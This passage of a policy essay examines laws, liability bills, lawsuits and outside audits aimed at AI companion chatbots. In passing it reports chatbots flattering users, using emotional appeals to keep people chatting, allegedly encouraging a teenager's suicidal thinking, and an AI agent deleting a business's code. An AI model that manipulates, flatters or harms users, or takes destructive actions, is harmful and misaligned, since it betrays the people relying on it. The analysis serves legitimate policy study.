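Measures in other states address companies' incentives more directly. Bernstein describes a Vermont law that bars online services, including companion platforms, from using designs that predictably cause emotional harm or compulsive use in minors. A North Carolina bill would bar chatbots from creating emotional dependence. Either rule would make some profitable designs illegal, whereas a company can comply with most of SB 243 and still train its chatbot to maximise the time users spend on it.

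State AI laws have faced federal opposition. In 2025, Congress came close to passing a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, but the Senate rejected it. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, though the national law he also requested made an exception for child safety. The original FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July 2026, would have set uniform national standards for developers of the most advanced models. Its sponsors wanted to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of those bills had reached the House floor by mid-September.

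The mood in Congress had shifted by December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious proposals: a revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. All three concern the dangers of the most advanced models, but a chatbot that passes every cyberattack safety test could still encourage a lonely user to keep chatting for another hour.

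The GUARD Act, a separate bipartisan bill, is closer to Barcay's concern because it would ban AI companions for minors. In *Reducing the Potential Harms of AI Companions*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the founder of the Center for AI and Digital Policy calls such a ban a starting point for national policy. The ban would remove the reward for winning children's attachment but, like Australia's age limit, leave the product unchanged for adults. The AI LEAD Act, a product liability bill, could affect designs for users of any age.

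In July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but those duties would not have covered AI companions, which aren't on the high-risk list. The proposed Digital Fairness Act matters more for them. Goutbeek wants it to restrict advertising on AI products that people use for emotional support, and to forbid tricks such as emotional appeals to stop a user from leaving a chat. He expected the proposal in the second half of 2026, and EU laws usually take years to get from proposal to enforcement. In the US, most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed, so even if Congress had passed it in December 2026, they would have begun in mid-2028, more than a year after the later of Barcay's two dates.

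## Why Barcay does not rely on companies to regulate themselves

Barcay's third lesson is not to rely on self-regulation, meaning safety rules that companies set for themselves and can drop without legal penalty. His argument is mainly about financial incentives. "The market manages risk when harms appear on balance sheets," he told Project Liberty, adding that many AI products are "nowhere close" to that point. If a chatbot worsens a user's delusions, the user and the family are harmed, while the company still collects the subscription or advertising revenue. People at the company may care about the harm, but the company has no financial reason to prevent it.

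Harris (2024) had made the same case in *The Economist*, writing in *Tristan Harris on How AI Worsens Ills Caused by Social Media* that AI companies would take safety more seriously only if the law exposed them to "meaningful financial losses". Barcay doesn't think the race between AI companies is inevitable. He said in *The Narrow Path*, a Center for Humane Technology podcast conversation with the economist Sam Hammond, that "whether we're racing to one goal or another is a choice". But that choice is hard for one company to make alone.

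### A race between two companies

Suppose two companies sell rival chatbots, and each could add a manipulative feature, such as emotional appeals that keep users from ending a chat. The example and its numbers are invented and not Barcay's. The table gives one company's profit.

| | Rival holds back | Rival ships the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Company holds back | 10 | 4 |
| Company ships the feature | 13 | 7 |

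Shipping the feature earns the company 3 more whatever its rival does. The rival faces the same payoffs, so both ship and earn 7 each, although each would have earned 10 if both had held back. A joint promise to hold back doesn't solve this, because each company still gains 3 by breaking it.

Now suppose the feature does 10 units of harm to users. If the company has a 10% chance of having to pay for that harm, its expected cost is 1, and shipping is still more profitable than holding back. If the chance is 40%, the expected cost is 4, and holding back is more profitable. The company would earn 10 rather than 9 if its rival also holds back, and 4 rather than 3 if its rival ships. The break-even chance is 30%, or 60% if courts award only half the harm, so the law doesn't have to catch every case.

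The example leaves out users, who sometimes punish a company themselves, as they did over the flattering version of GPT-4o. Two companies that compete for years might also restrain themselves for fear of retaliation, though that is difficult when neither can see how the other trains its models.

### Treating AI as a product

Barcay favours product liability, which makes a manufacturer pay when a defective design or missing warning causes harm. Lawyers disagree about whether it applies to software, because software can be either a product or a service, and the rules for services are usually weaker. Product cases rely on two main standards, negligence and strict liability. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* explains that negligence depends on whether a company took reasonable precautions. Under strict liability, the company must pay for harm caused by a dangerous defect however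 careful it was.

In *A Liability Framework for AI Companions*, Gordon-Tapiero applies this law to the attachment economy. She argues that courts could treat an AI companion as defective if its maker designed it to maximise engagement and encourage dependence. A company that knows its companion harms vulnerable users should at least have to warn them.

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* would put this approach into federal law. Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the bill in September 2025. Durbin said that "Big Tech's time to police itself is over", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*. CHT endorsed the bill in *New AI LEAD Act Sets Out to Hold Companies Liable*. The bill would let people and state attorneys general sue a developer for careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise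 about the product, or a defect that made it unreasonably dangerous. Companies could not use their terms of service to avoid liability.

The bill's definition of "design", which matters most for chatbots, includes the choice of training data, the training itself and any unexpected behaviour that results. A claimant would not have to prove that an engineer meant the chatbot to flatter people. Proving such intent is the difficulty with the EU's ban on purposeful manipulation. The claimant would usually have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. For the flattering GPT-4o, the version that OpenAI restored is an obvious candidate for the alternative design. The bill also defines an AI system broadly enough to include the recommender systems behind social media feeds, so it would cover both of CHT's "contacts" with AI.

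The AI LEAD Act has made little progress. The Senate sent it to the Judiciary Committee the day it was introduced, according to BillTrack50. Two more senators, Peter Welch and Angus King, cosponsored it in March 2026, but PRIA's *AI LEAD Act* page showed no roll-call vote by late August. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Newer liability bills are narrower. One from Hawley and Chris Murphy concerns hacking by AI agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*), and the CLAIM Act would help third parties sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

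The Center for Humane Technology's AI Roadmap goes beyond lawsuits. The center's policy staff described its seven principles in *Here's Our Roadmap to a Better AI Future*. They want the law to treat AI as a product, hold companies responsible for harmful designs instead of blaming users, and deny AI systems legal personhood. They also want designers to stop making chatbots seem human. Policy director Camille Carlton said that AI companies can't "grade their own homework", and the Roadmap calls for independent safety tests before release, regular audits and protection for whistleblowers. Asked for the most important change, her colleague Pete Furlong chose clear accountability.

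### The first cases

Families have already begun suing under existing law. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, took his own life after an intimate relationship with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the chatbot's maker, Character Technologies, and Google, which had helped develop the technology. In May 2025 a judge let *Garcia v. Character Technologies* proceed despite the company's free-speech defence (MacCarthy, 2025, *AI Companies Should be Liable for the Illegal Conduct of AI Chatbots*). The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot's design was defective. A settlement does make companies pay for a harm, but it gives other companies little guidance about what the law requires.

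In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicidal thinking. OpenAI denied responsibility and argued that he had misused the product. The AI LEAD Act would weaken this kind of defence, because its strict liability rule covers misuse that a developer could reasonably foresee. CHT has supported both families' lawsuits, so it is not neutral about them.

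Social media companies faced juries before AI companies did. In March 2026, jurors in Los Angeles found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded about $6 million to a young woman who said she had become addicted to their services as a child. Her lawyers challenged the services' design, including endless scrolling and automatic playback, because federal law largely protects platforms from lawsuits over what their users post. The same week, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading people about children's safety on its platforms.

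These sums are small for Meta. At its 2024 revenue, it takes in $6 million about every 20 minutes and $375 million in less than a day. But thousands of similar claims were pending, and 2,000 awards of $6 million would total $12 billion. The verdicts support Barcay's view that courts can make design choices cost companies money, but they came long after the business had become entrenched.

### Objections to relying on lawsuits

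Proving cause is the most serious difficulty. American civil courts generally require a claimant to show that the product more likely than not caused the injury. Suppose a chatbot raises the rate of severe breakdowns among its users from 2 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000. The chance that it caused any particular breakdown is then only one in three. If the claimants have no other evidence, they all lose, and the company pays nothing for the third of the breakdowns that its chatbot caused.

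Chat logs can help because they record what a chatbot told the person who was harmed. The AI LEAD Act would also let courts infer a defect from an incident that other causes don't fully explain, if defects ordinarily cause incidents of that kind. That would help a business whose AI agent deleted its code more than it would help the family of a depressed teenager, because depression has many causes.

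Companies also invoke freedom of speech. Character.AI argued that its users had a right to receive what the chatbot wrote, and two digital-rights groups, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, urged higher courts to take that right seriously. Carlton replied that protecting a chatbot's output as speech would be a first step towards making the chatbot a legal person, and that victims would then have to sue the chatbot instead of the company. This seems exaggerated, since readers have a right to receive books and that right doesn't make a book a legal person.

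MacCarthy's better answer is to make a company liable whenever a human who gave the same advice would be, with the same free-speech defences. That works well for dangerous medical advice, but a friend who flatters someone breaks no law, so the rule would miss most sycophancy. A lawsuit over how the company trained the chatbot might cover sycophancy, because the complaint would be about a business decision rather than any one sentence. The AI LEAD Act says that it does not affect expressive speech, but that would not bind a court applying the Constitution.

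Another objection is that courts act only after someone has been hurt. Liability can still change behaviour beforehand, as in the two-company example, if executives expect to pay. LawAI, a legal research group, says one advantage of liability is that it can work even when people disagree about how dangerous AI is. Unlike a regulator deciding whether to ban something, a court doesn't have to predict the harm, because it has already happened. But for the gravest risks, compensation comes too late. Lawfare points out that the United States uses both methods for medicines, with safety reviews before sale and lawsuits afterwards. The Roadmap calls for testing AI before release, which would similarly combine early checks with liability.

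Lyons (2025), in *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*, argues that special penalties for AI will discourage people from using it and favour rich companies over start-ups and charities. He has a point about legal costs, since a large company can more easily afford to defend a lawsuit, even one it wins. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg, in *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, raises a concern about fairness, because the AI LEAD Act would allow lawsuits over harms that occurred before it passed.

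But a small company can escape liability by going bankrupt. If a start-up with assets of 2 has a 40% chance of owing 10, its expected loss is only 0.8, which is less than the 3 it gains by shipping the manipulative feature. Liability may therefore burden careful start-ups while failing to deter reckless ones. The AI LEAD Act partly deals with this by letting victims claim from the business that deployed the system if the developer is insolvent. Compulsory insurance is another solution, though insurers would need better data on how often chatbots harm people.

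Some harms have no single victim. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, hostile posts made people slightly colder towards the other party, but nobody could sue over such a change, even if it happened to millions of people. The AI LEAD Act allows class actions and counts emotional distress as a harm, but a plaintiff must still show an injury. Product liability would therefore miss much of what CHT blames on social media, including polarisation. It suits the most severe cases of attachment to chatbots much better than the gradual loss of human intimacy that worries Zak Stein.

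### Access that companies can withdraw

Lawsuits would be less necessary if companies let outsiders check their products and publish the results. Belli, who co-founded Twitter's machine learning ethics team in 2017, recalls in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* (2026) that social media companies began letting researchers see internal data, then changed their minds. In 2021 Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying how political advertisers targeted users. Twitter ended free data access for academics in 2023, and Meta shut down CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking posts on Facebook and Instagram, in 2024.

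AI companies have recently allowed much closer inspection. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a six-person team from METR, a nonprofit that assesses advanced AI models. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto the team's conclusions. However, Anthropic can require the team to remove some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

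OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with more limited agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Apollo's team of six will spend four months at the company, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project.

| | Facebook, 2021 | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
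|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders | New York University researchers | METR | METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire, Transluce |
| Who can end the access | Facebook, which did | Anthropic, since no law requires it | OpenAI, by not renewing short pilots |
| Who can edit the findings | Only the researchers | Anthropic can require redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

The New York University team could see far less than METR can, but Facebook had no right to edit its work. METR's first report under the new arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows why that matters. The evaluators wrote that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions,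 so readers know that something is missing. They have to trust METR's judgement, which is still better than having to trust Anthropic's.

OpenAI's programme also falls short of the "employee level" access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, still welcomed it because nobody was forcing OpenAI to do anything. He is right to give the company credit, but OpenAI can also end a programme it started voluntarily. Apollo Research, itself an evaluator, warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such work "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings.

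These arrangements are evidence against the most cynical view of self-regulation, since both companies have opened up more than the law required. But they do little to answer Barcay's concern about attachment. Apollo is looking for models that try to undermine human control, and METR's report was about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, so a company could pass both assessments while training its chatbot to keep lonely people talking. Transluce's work is closer to his concern, because it will examine whether OpenAI's tests detect manipulation, among other behaviours.

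Outsiders also depend more on a chatbot company's permission than they did on Facebook's. Belli notes that researchers can study a feed by collecting the public posts it shows people, but only the user and the company can see a private chat. He therefore wants the law to require outside checks. The EU's Digital Services Act already gives researchers a right to data from large platforms, but the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI models, rely mainly on companies' own tests, and the companies decide what counts as harmful. Belli's model is European food law, in which legislators define what is safe and public inspectors take samples.

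Auditing for emotional dependence is harder than inspecting food, because food inspectors know which bacteria to look for and how much is dangerous, while no regulator has an agreed limit for dependence. Auditors could start with something simpler, such as whether a company rewards its model for longer conversations or more frequent visits. Barcay wants companies to disclose this information, which would also help injured users prove their cases. In the two-company example, holding back would become the better choice if audits raised the chance of paying for the harm from 10% to 40%.

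The US government has also begun to press for outside checks. In early December 2026, Hashim and colleagues reported that a White House body called the SI Force had given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. A deadline makes it harder for a company to refuse an audit. The auditors' independence will depend on who chooses them, who pays them and whether the company can edit what they publish.
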